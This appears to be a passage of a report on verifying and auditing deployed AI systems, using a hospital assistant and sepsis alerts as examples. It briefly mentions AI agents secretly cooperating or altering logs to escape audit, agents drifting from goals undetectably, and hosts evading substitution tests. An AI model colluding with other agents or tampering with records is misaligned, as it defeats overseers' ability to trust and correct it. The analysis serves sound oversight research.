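Nine reviewers count as nine independent reviewers if *r* is 0 and as one if *r* is 1. As the panel grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, so adding correlated reviewers cannot raise *m* above that limit.

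*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine AI models from seven companies. When the models judged which of two answers was better, their errors had an average correlation of 0.44. The panel was therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99, independent judges, and a hundred such models would be equivalent to only 2.2. When the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, the correlation was 0.39 and the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. On this task, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items. They were wrong on 29 of those 319, an error rate of 9%, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

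Using models from different companies did not reduce shared mistakes much. The most correlated pair in the sentence task was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival developers. People also share mistakes, though apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent ones on comparable tasks.

These results give reason for caution about AI auditors, but they do not measure how well such auditors perform. The models classified short texts, which is very different from looking for faults in a deployed system, and newer models may have different weaknesses. In the sentence tasks, the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed.

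The formula describes how much an average varies, not how often every reviewer misses the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander report a calculation in which each of nine reviewers misses 10% of faults and the pairwise correlation is 0.44. The chance that a fault escapes all nine could be 0.9% or 4.6%, depending on how the hard faults are distributed. Since the same correlation fits both figures, an organisation that wants to know what its panel misses has to plant known faults and count how many get through.

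### Assumed and measured results

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different audits would find. In one example, an agent that checks invoices has already missed a fault. An internal audit team then runs a second agent from the same model family on logs that the provider controls. This arrangement can detect only two types of fault, and it finds and reports 5.9% of such faults.

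That number is 60% multiplied by 9.9%. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds. The 9.9% is the second agent's chance of catching what the first one missed, given a 10% miss rate and their assumption that the agents share the cause of 90% of their misses. Other plausible values for the two assumed shares give results between 2.0% and 15.7%. Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume that the other two types of fault, altered logs and secret cooperation between the agents, leave no usable trace in logs that the provider can rewrite. The audit therefore finds none of these faults, regardless of the two shares.

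In the same calculation, an in-house team with different technology and tamper-proof records finds at least 51.6% of every type of fault, while an outside firm that uses the audited company's model family finds only 8.9% of the type it detects least well. These figures are not a sound basis for choosing an auditor, because they leave out anything that human auditors find for themselves and do not penalise false alarms. Ghanem and Al-Bander state clearly that they calculated the consequences of a model and did not measure real audits.

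One software experiment measures part of this, and its results cast some doubt on the technology grade. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small services and tests for them, then measured how many of 46 deliberately planted faults different sets of tests caught. The builder's own tests caught 85.1%. A second copy of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation, wrote tests that caught 95.4%. In the same role, GPT-5.5, from a different company, wrote tests that caught 85.1%.

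Starting fresh therefore helped, but changing vendors did not. However, Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the job. The builder's programs also contained no faults of their own, so the experiment could not show whether a second Claude would miss the mistakes that the first one makes, which is the risk Ghanem and Al-Bander have in mind. For now, it is sensible to always separate the checker from the builder's work, and to treat using a different vendor as a possible benefit that still needs testing.

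The experiment also produced false alarms. If the developers had blocked a release whenever one of the second Claude's tests failed, they would have blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 runs. The main cause was a defect in the researchers' own testing software, but after they corrected for it, the figure was still 8 of 15. A person therefore has to check why a test failed before acting on it.

### How much an auditor can see

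Independence is of little use to an auditor who sees only what the company has published. For audits of frontier companies, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The higher the level, the more access the auditor needs to areas such as the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff.

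Level 1 is the most thorough kind of audit that anyone carries out today. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2 the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less of what the company says on trust, and examines risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 would depend even less on trust, and at level 4 the auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so even the best current audit cannot rule out the possibility that the company has deceived the auditor.

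Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that even an auditor who can see everything inside a system may be looking at files that the company could have rewritten, so access does not guarantee the integrity of the records.

Several of the people who proposed the four levels work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical obstacles well, but they also have an interest in a larger market for audits. Their proposal focuses on frontier developers and on risks such as misuse, model theft and harmful behaviour. A level 2 audit of a company like OpenAI could give a hospital useful information about the model underlying its assistant, but it would be unlikely to reveal that the assistant gets drug doses wrong for patients with kidney disease.

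### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories, with privileges similar to an employee's and access to models before release. Anthropic then partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues, who describe these arrangements, report that disagreements over publishing the findings have already arisen, and that limited time and information raise doubts about how good the evaluations can be.

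The pledges could improve access considerably, since developers have previously restricted what outside evaluators could see and given them very little time. But a company that invites evaluators can still decide whom to invite, what they may examine and when they leave. On the scale above, an outside firm that the company hires and pays gets a 2 for control, the same score the Gujarat auditors started with.

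The right to publish is probably the most important of these terms. If the company can veto a report, it can commission ten evaluations and release only the best one, which is still selective reporting even though an outside evaluator wrote it. Companies do have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and publishing a shorter statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. The company could dispute a finding but could not suppress it.

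### What US law requires

American lawmakers have started to create a profession of AI verifiers but have done much less to require their use. Kalkar and colleagues survey the laws and bills as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who has to undergo an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Nobody; the state may approve up to five verifiers for a pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
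| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody; organisations may apply for official status as verifiers |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody; AI auditors must register by 2029 |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months |

Under SB 813, an organisation that wants official status as a verifier must satisfy California's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers and deployers do not have to hire a verifier. Official status could still be useful, because a hospital could require a report from a designated verifier before it buys a product. But a voluntary scheme will tend to attract vendors that expect to pass, and buyers will learn little from a missing report while most products lack one.

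Connecticut gives companies an incentive to seek verification by letting them use the result to support their case in a civil lawsuit. This makes a favourable report more useful to companies, and so makes a lenient verifier more attractive. The reliability of the reports will depend largely on how carefully the state chooses its five verifiers and whether anyone repeats their work.

Illinois is the only state in the table that requires audits. Its law, SB 315, covers catastrophic risks from large frontier developers and requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of those companies. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law does not specify who decides which auditors qualify. Neither SB 315 nor the federal bill would require a check of the sepsis alert or the hospital's assistant. Any such requirement would have to come from medical-device rules, where those apply.

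New York City's law on bias audits is much closer to ordinary deployments. But Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the law's definition of independence covers only who controls the auditor. An auditor could meet that definition while using the same model family as the hiring tool and relying on logs that the vendor could have changed.

### Who should pay the auditor

If the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, an honest auditor risks losing the next contract. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that couldn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. The Gujarat trial is stronger evidence because it measured the effect of changing the arrangement.

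Alternatively, the company could still pay while a regulator gets more control. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside expert to review a financial firm, and the firm pays whether it or the regulator appoints the expert. This works when the regulator already suspects a problem, but less well for routine approval, because someone has to decide each time that a review is necessary.

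Companies could also endow a trust. Meta put an initial $130 million into one for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on content. The trust, not Meta, holds the contracts with board members, but the board would eventually run out of money if Meta stopped contributing. Public funding would avoid this dependence, but it would make taxpayers cover the risks of private products and expose the evaluators to budget cuts.

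Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fee. Companies would pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. Drug companies already pay fees that support the FDA's reviews of their products. American public companies also pay for the board that oversees their auditors, but they still hire the auditors themselves, so this is a precedent for the fee but not for having an administrator choose the evaluators.

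Of these options, the compulsory fund is closest to what worked in Gujarat, and on present evidence it is the best. However, qualified AI evaluators are scarce, and many share professional and social circles with the staff of the companies they assess. Paying them from a fund and assigning them at random would not remove those ties. An administrator would also have to match evaluators to subjects, because an expert in cybersecurity may be unable to judge evidence about sepsis. Proper audits also cost more. The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly twice the usual price, partly because it paid for measurements that auditors had been skipping.

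Repeat checks need not add much work. In the earlier example of a thousand hospitals, shared product reviews took 2,000 working days and local checks took 40,000. Repeating one in five product reviews, the same share as in Gujarat, would add 400 days, or about 1% of the total. Repeating one in five local checks would add another 8,000 days. The local checks may need repeating just as much, since a hospital that has already paid for a tool can be as keen as the vendor to see it pass.

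## Showing that the tested system is the one in service

Suppose an honest evaluator tests the hospital's assistant in March and finds it good enough. In April the vendor rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. In May the company that hosts the model starts running it at lower numerical precision to save money. The product keeps its name. The March report still describes the tested system accurately, but that system is no longer in use.

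### What can change under one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) groups such changes by where they happen. A developer can change the model by training it further or by storing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely. The developer or vendor can also change what surrounds the model, such as the system prompt, the filters that block some requests and answers, the documents the model can search, the tools it can use, or the routing rules that decide which model answers. A model may also behave differently in a company's own chatbot than in its API, the interface through which other firms' software sends requests.

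Some of these changes are public. DeepSeek's release notes list ten releases over nineteen months behind the single API name "deepseek-chat". A hospital whose software used that name would have received each new model without changing anything. Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not, so an evaluation of GPT-5 through one service does not fully describe how it behaves through the other.

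Sometimes even the developer does not know that its system has changed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. Nobody detected the faults for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A duty to disclose changes would not have helped during those weeks.

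### What developers publish

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, or 44.4%, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. They also checked the documentation of seven hosts, which are companies that run other developers' models, against four criteria. Six of the seven met three of them.

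| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| Instructions for requesting a version that will not change | 5 |
| A list of which version each general name currently points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way to match an API response to the evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 |

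The zero in the last row matters more than the average, because a developer can earn points for giving long notice before it retires a model, but this does not help a hospital find out which system an evaluation describes. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while API customers request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which dated version produced the results.

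Anthropic came closest to showing that the system it tested is the one in service. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that it evaluated the final released version, which customers can request by a fixed name. But some of the report's figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers also have to take Anthropic's word that requests to that name reach the same weights, prompt and filters that it tested.

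One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies separately, so we do not know how often two raters would agree. The study covers only public information, so a low score is not evidence that a company secretly changes its models, and a large customer may be able to get more by contract. The zero is more reliable than the average, because a single counterexample would refute it and Abraham and Bucknall searched for one.

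Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, reached a compatible result from a different sample. Azarang reviewed the documentation of 47 platforms for building and running software or AI systems and found none that by default fingerprints the whole configuration of model, instructions, tools and retrieval settings. Azarang used an AI model to grade the documentation, so the exact counts warrant caution, although a second pass graded every platform without access to the first grades.

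### Fixed version identifiers

The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to record exactly which version it tested, and for the hospital to request only that version. This works only if the version's name always refers to the same system. Sixteen of the 27 AI platforms in Azarang's survey give each configuration a numbered version by default, but the company assigns these numbers, and what they refer to can change. Google's Vertex AI, for instance, keeps an unalterable record of each version of an agent, but some entries are addresses of stored files, and somebody could replace those files.

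A content hash is much harder to misapply. It is a short string that a program calculates from the files themselves, so changing even one character of a system prompt produces a different string. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by such a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that the other companies could do something similar.

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can calculate the hash itself. If the model is hosted, the hospital still depends on the host to run the files that the hash describes. The hash also covers only the files used to calculate it. In Ollama, a program for running models locally, the hash covers the weights, the system prompt and some settings, but not the rest of the serving configuration.

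### Comparing outputs

Customers can test the host's word by examining the answers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for a host that answers some requests with a cheaper model than the customer paid for. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model's weights and sends the host 200 ordinary prompts. The auditor then runs the advertised model locally to measure how surprising it finds each word (more exactly, each token) of each answer. If *s* is the surprise at one token, *H* is the average surprise the model would expect there and *σ²* is the variance, the score for the whole answer is

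*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ²*

A high *z* means that the advertised model would be unlikely to write that answer. But an honest host may have set the model to choose unusual words more often, which raises every answer's score. The test therefore adjusts for the setting that best centres the batch's scores on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the limit on these outliers, the auditor generates answers from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models tested, more than 5 outliers in 200 counted as evidence of substitution.

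The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 apparently honest commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one host). Mei and colleagues then simulated dishonest hosts that swapped 10% of answers. The test caught at least 69% of these hosts in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test setting. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Earlier tests did much worse against partial swaps. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a method that compared samples of text did no better than chance once the host substituted 20% of answers.

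The new test, however, can miss nearly all hosts that substitute the previous release of the same model. When that release ran on its developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the test caught at most 7% of the simulated hosts, even if they swapped a quarter of their answers. It caught 69% of hosts that swapped 10% of their answers when a different company served the same release. An auditor could not know in advance which case applied.

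The test also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. This is a false alarm if the goal is to catch a cheating host, but it is correct if the goal is to check whether the March evaluation still applies, because the evaluator did not test the model with that prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) reports the same problem with text-based tests and compares the tools models choose rather than the text they write. Its test distinguished all 630 pairs of models its developers tried.

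A hospital cannot run the test by Mei and colleagues on Claude or GPT-6, because the developers do not release the weights. It can still check whether an endpoint has changed over time. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible next tokens. They found 2.2 probable changes per endpoint per year at one host, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many hosts, return these probabilities.

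The 2026 method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the text. It relies on inputs for which the model's two favourite next tokens are almost tied. If the model's internal scores for them differ by *d*, and the temperature setting (which controls randomness) is *T*, the first token appears with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

When a model's two most likely next tokens are exactly tied, each appears half the time. If a tiny change to the model then moves the difference between their logits, *d*, from 0 to 0.01, and the temperature, *T*, is 0.001, the first token appears 99.995% of the time. With an ordinary input, *d* might move from 1 to 1.01, and the first token appears practically every time either way, so the change doesn't show in the output. To find near-ties, Chauvin and colleagues sent random inputs three times each and kept those that produced different answers. For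 most commercial endpoints, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

An evaluator could record a set of these inputs and answers on the day of the evaluation, and the hospital could repeat them every night. The hospital could then check, without the developer's help, whether the running system still matches the one evaluated. A mismatch would not show what had changed or whether it mattered, since either new hardware or a new model can cause one. A dishonest host might also learn to recognise the repeated inputs and send only those to the original model. Contracts may also forbid these checks. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. A hospital should negotiate permission before it buys.

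### Signed records

Secure hardware could supply stronger proof. A protected part of the processor calculates a hash of the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the operator cannot extract. An auditor can compare the signed hash with the one in the evaluation report. This makes it very hard for a host to run one model on that machine while claiming to run another.

The signature proves only that a particular machine loaded particular files. It does not prove that a nurse's question went to that machine unless the host also signs each answer, because routing happens before the question reaches the machine. It does not cover a database of clinical guidelines on another server, which staff may edit every day. It also cannot link the machine to the evaluation unless the evaluator recorded the hash of the tested files.

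That last failure is easy to overlook. Azarang describes a software pipeline with automated tests and a compulsory check before release. In all fourteen evidence records for one build, the field that should have identified the tested system was empty. The pipeline still approved the release, and none of its checks detected the omission.

Azarang also examined 15 public software projects that had adopted signed records of how they build their releases. Only seven had published releases that an outsider could check, and the signed records matched in five of those. The projects used software signatures on ordinary programs, not hardware signatures on AI systems, but the results suggest that adopting the technology does not guarantee usable evidence.

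### Following one change through a register

Once a hospital knows that something has changed, it has to decide which tests to repeat, because repeating all of them after every edit would cost too much. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register that lists the components each piece of evidence depends on and rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. Someone then classes each change as a patch, a minor change or a major one, and a table gives the consequence.

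| Dependency on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing approval until a deadline, but cannot support a new or wider one. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved. The people who granted the approval must reconsider it whenever any of its supporting evidence needs a retest or becomes invalid.

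Suppose the vendor adds one sentence to the assistant's system prompt, telling it to keep answers under 100 words. The hospital holds four pieces of evidence, with the following dependencies, invented for this example.

| Evidence | Dependency on the prompt | If the edit is a patch | If it is minor | If it is major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses requests outside its approved use | Critical, because the prompt tells it to refuse | Review | Retest | Invalid |
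| It answers questions about drug doses accurately | Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Pharmacists notice wrong answers in a drill | Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |
| Separate software blocks access to other patients' records | None | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The evidence about patient records stays valid in every case because the block does not depend on what the model does, which is another advantage of enforcing a limit outside the model. Whether the other evidence stays valid depends on how somebody classes the edit. A one-sentence edit about answer length looks like a patch, so the dosing evidence would stand and nobody would recheck it. But a shorter answer might leave out the warning about kidney function, which is the mistake the hospital has most reason to fear.

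Small edits to text can have large effects. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which changing the spacing or the order of multiple-choice answers moved a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more. They want every score to have an expiry date, and Srivastava's register also includes review dates. These dates limit how long a misclassified edit can go unnoticed, but they don't prevent the misclassification. It would be safer to treat any prompt edit as at least minor until a short test shows otherwise, and to have someone other than the vendor classify it.

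Srivastava's example is an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds. A patch to its prompt leaves all four pieces of evidence valid, while a major change to its model invalidates one, requires retesting for another and review for a third, and leaves the fourth valid. The example shows that the rules give a definite result once somebody has listed the dependencies and classified the change. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether different reviewers would agree on the status of the same evidence, or validated the register in practice. The rules also do not cover small patches that add up to a large change.

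### Deciding which changes count

Regulators face the same difficulty as the hospital. Abraham and Bucknall object that existing frameworks require action after a "material" or "substantial" change but seldom tie those words to a measurable change in behaviour. They propose three triggers with different consequences.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
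| Behavioural drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set distance | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to the prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

This sensibly avoids treating every edit alike. Every prompt change creates a log entry, which takes little effort, but it leads to a full evaluation only if behaviour changes enough. Abraham and Bucknall do not settle the hardest question, which is how much change is enough.

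Suppose the assistant answers 90% of questions correctly, and the hospital tests it on 500 new questions after each weekly edit. Even if the edit has no effect, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points. If a fall of 2 points or more triggers an evaluation, chance alone would trigger one about 15% of the time, or seven or eight times a year. Raising the threshold to 5 points would nearly eliminate these needless evaluations, but the hospital would then miss a real fall of 3 points about 84% of the time. At 10,000 questions a year, that fall would mean 300 more wrong answers.

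Asking more questions is the only way to reduce missed falls and false alarms together. With about 2,700 questions per test and a trigger at 1.9 points, the hospital would catch a real 3-point fall 90% of the time and have a 1% chance of a false alarm. It would usually need fewer questions if it reused the same ones in each test, because differences between questions would no longer add noise. But a developer could then tune the system to the known questions while it got worse at others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the questions or keeping some private, which would reduce but not remove this problem.

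The choice of baseline matters as much as the threshold. If each of ten edits lowers accuracy by one point, and the hospital compares each version only with the previous one, a 5-point trigger will probably never go off, even though accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The hospital should always compare the current version with the one it approved, which also covers some of the accumulated patches that Srivastava's rules leave out.

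The component trigger works only if someone knows that a component has changed, so it would have missed the faults at Anthropic until engineers found them. The other two triggers could catch such a fault if someone runs the tests on a schedule and not only after an announced edit. But tests on fixed questions will not reveal a fall in performance caused by a change in the hospital's patients rather than in the system.

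## Detecting failure and drift after release

A system can get worse without anybody changing it. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model for predicting sepsis in intensive care. Researchers trained it on patients from 2008 to 2010 and ran it on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. Checking a content hash would not have detected the decline, because the files stayed the same.

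### What can change

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of change: in the inputs (covariate shift), in the relation between inputs and correct answers (concept drift), and in how common the condition is, as when flu rises seasonally (label shift). People may also start using the system differently, which can harm patients even if every score is as accurate as before.

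| What changes | Example for the sepsis alert | What the hospital needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new virus fills the wards with feverish patients | Vital signs and test results, compared with last year's |
| Relation between inputs and correct answers | Doctors start ordering cultures and antibiotics sooner, so more patients with the same readings meet the definition of sepsis | Confirmed diagnoses |
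| Use | Nurses tire of false alerts and stop responding | The time from each alert to an assessment |

A case like the one in the first row may have occurred at the University of Michigan, which paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The pause came within four weeks of the first COVID-19 admission there. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the change in patients could have made the model less accurate, but notes that even accurate alerts are disruptive when staff are overstretched. The pause therefore doesn't prove that the model got worse.

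A change in the inputs is the easiest to detect, because the hospital doesn't need to know who had sepsis. But such a change may be harmless, so an alarm about inputs is only a reason to look further. The relation between the inputs and sepsis can also change while the inputs still look normal.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model, the best-known failure that researchers found after release, seems to have been weak from the start, so drift was probably not the cause. Epic released the first version in 2018 and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis,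 or 67%. It also added little to what doctors were already doing, because it flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics promptly.

Much of the gap came from different definitions of a correct answer. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that definition by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. Wong and colleagues used a definition closer to the official US ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not clinically meaningful.

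Later work mostly supported the lower figure. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the first version and found an AUC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

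The second version is better. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for it, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found 0.82 to 0.92, so the developer's claim held up this time. However, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, 95 organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first. Michigan's own hospital, where Wong and colleagues had found the problem, ran alerts from the first version until it switched in November 2024. Hospitals can evidently keep using a model after its failure has been detected, and the section on withdrawing approval covers what should happen then.

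### Choosing what to sample

Wong and colleagues checked the system once, using old records. Monitoring repeats such a check while the system is in use, so the hospital has to decide which patients to include, how to find out whether they had sepsis, and what result should raise an alarm.

The records of patients the tool flagged show only how many alerts were false. To count missed cases, somebody has to look at patients who got no alert. In the earlier example, the tool flagged 230 of 1,000 patients and missed 10 of the 50 with sepsis. Those 10 are among 770 unflagged patients, so a reviewer who reads 100 of their charts at random will find 1.3 missed cases on average, and about a quarter of the time will find none. It is much more efficient to start from patients diagnosed with sepsis and check how many the tool had flagged, but this leaves out patients whose sepsis was never diagnosed.

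The hospital then needs to choose one definition of sepsis and keep to it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the same model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that switched definitions halfway through the year could easily mistake the resulting change for drift. The study also tracked performance weekly for five and a half months and detected no drift, which is useful evidence, but only about one hospital group over a short period.

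Dolin and colleagues describe two rules for the alarm. The hospital can test whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance since approval, or whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum. The first rule detects deterioration even when the system is still acceptable, while the second can miss a large fall in a system that started out very good. It would be sensible to use both rules and to set the tolerance and the minimum in advance.

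### Fifty-two tests a year

Suppose the hospital runs an ordinary statistical test every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, and the hospital should expect two or three. If it runs the test separately on ten groups of patients each week, it should expect 26 a year.

Cutting the false-alarm rate of each weekly test to 0.1% would bring the yearly chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. But each test uses only that week's data, so the hospital would detect a problem only if a single week's evidence were very strong. Sequential methods avoid this by combining evidence across weeks.

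One such method keeps a running score. Say the hospital confirms ten cases of sepsis a week, the tool normally misses 20% of them, and the hospital wants to know whether the miss rate has doubled to 40%. The score starts at 1. The hospital multiplies it by 2 (0.4/0.2) for each case the tool misses and by 0.75 (0.6/0.8) for each case the tool catches.

If the miss rate is still 20%, the average multiplier is

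0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1

so the score has no tendency to rise on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often the hospital looks at it. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely. If the miss rate really has doubled, the score typically grows by about 11% per case and reaches 20 after about 29 cases, or three weeks.

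That delay applies only if the fault is present from the start. While the tool works normally, the score typically shrinks by about 9% per case. After twenty good weeks it is around one hundred-millionth, and if the miss rate then doubled, the alarm would take another twenty weeks to go off.

The hospital can fix this by starting a new score each week and averaging all 52, counting each as 1 until it starts. The average still doesn't tend to rise, so the 5% limit holds for the whole year. But a score that starts on the day the fault appears must reach 52 × 20, or 1,040, to trigger the alarm by itself. That takes about 66 cases, or nearly seven weeks.

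An ordinary weekly test that sounds an alarm whenever the tool misses five or more of ten cases would find the same fault in under three weeks on average, but it would also raise at least one false alarm in about 82% of years. The slower method avoids those false alarms but takes about four weeks longer to find the fault, which causes roughly eight more missed cases in that time. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. If somebody only has to read thirty more charts, one or two false alarms a year add little work, and I expect most hospitals would do better with the ordinary test. If the alarm switches the tool off, the slower method is safer.

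Small faults are much harder to find. If the miss rate rises from 20% to 25%, a score designed to detect that change needs about 940 cases to reach 1,040, and this hospital sees only 520 a year. Twenty such hospitals could collect 940 cases in under five weeks by pooling their results, although pooling would dilute the evidence of a fault that affected only one of them.

CUSUM charts, which researchers have already used to track the inputs of medical AI, instead reset the score to 1 whenever good weeks push it below 1. This is simpler, but it controls the average time between false alarms rather than the chance of ever having one.

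### Late and missing answers

These delays assume that the hospital learns who had sepsis within the week. If confirming a diagnosis takes a month, every delay grows by a month. Dolin and colleagues therefore discuss substitutes that arrive sooner, such as laboratory results, billing codes, or readmission within 30 days in place of a 90-day outcome. But a substitute can be wrong or become less reliable, and billing codes helped make Epic's first model look better than it was. Dolin and colleagues also suggest choosing which charts to review by how much each would reveal. This saves work if the test accounts for the selection.

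For some patients, the correct diagnosis is never recorded. The evaluation of the second version of Epic's sepsis model counted a patient as septic only if doctors eventually ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both missed a case, the patient was recorded as not having sepsis, and the model's failure to alert was counted as correct. These are the cases in which a working alert would have helped most. A hospital can find some of them by reviewing the charts of patients who died or deteriorated without treatment for sepsis.

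Analysis can't recover an answer that the records don't contain. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Ineliminable Anchor* for AI agents that may drift from their goals. If two runs leave identical records but only one has drifted, a monitor that reads only the records must give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one. Adding monitors that read the same records doesn't help. Their example is a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so somebody has to search for the paper. The proof rules out a monitor that is always right, but a statistical monitor may still be right most of the time.

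### When a warning prevents the outcome

Acting on a correct alert can also remove the evidence that it was correct. Suppose a tool warns nurses when a patient is about to deteriorate. It flags 100 of 1,000 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help. Ten other patients deteriorate without being flagged. The nurses respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations.

| | If nobody responded | After the nurses respond |
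|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who get worse | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Alerts that look correct | 40% | 10% |
| Patients getting worse whom the tool had flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

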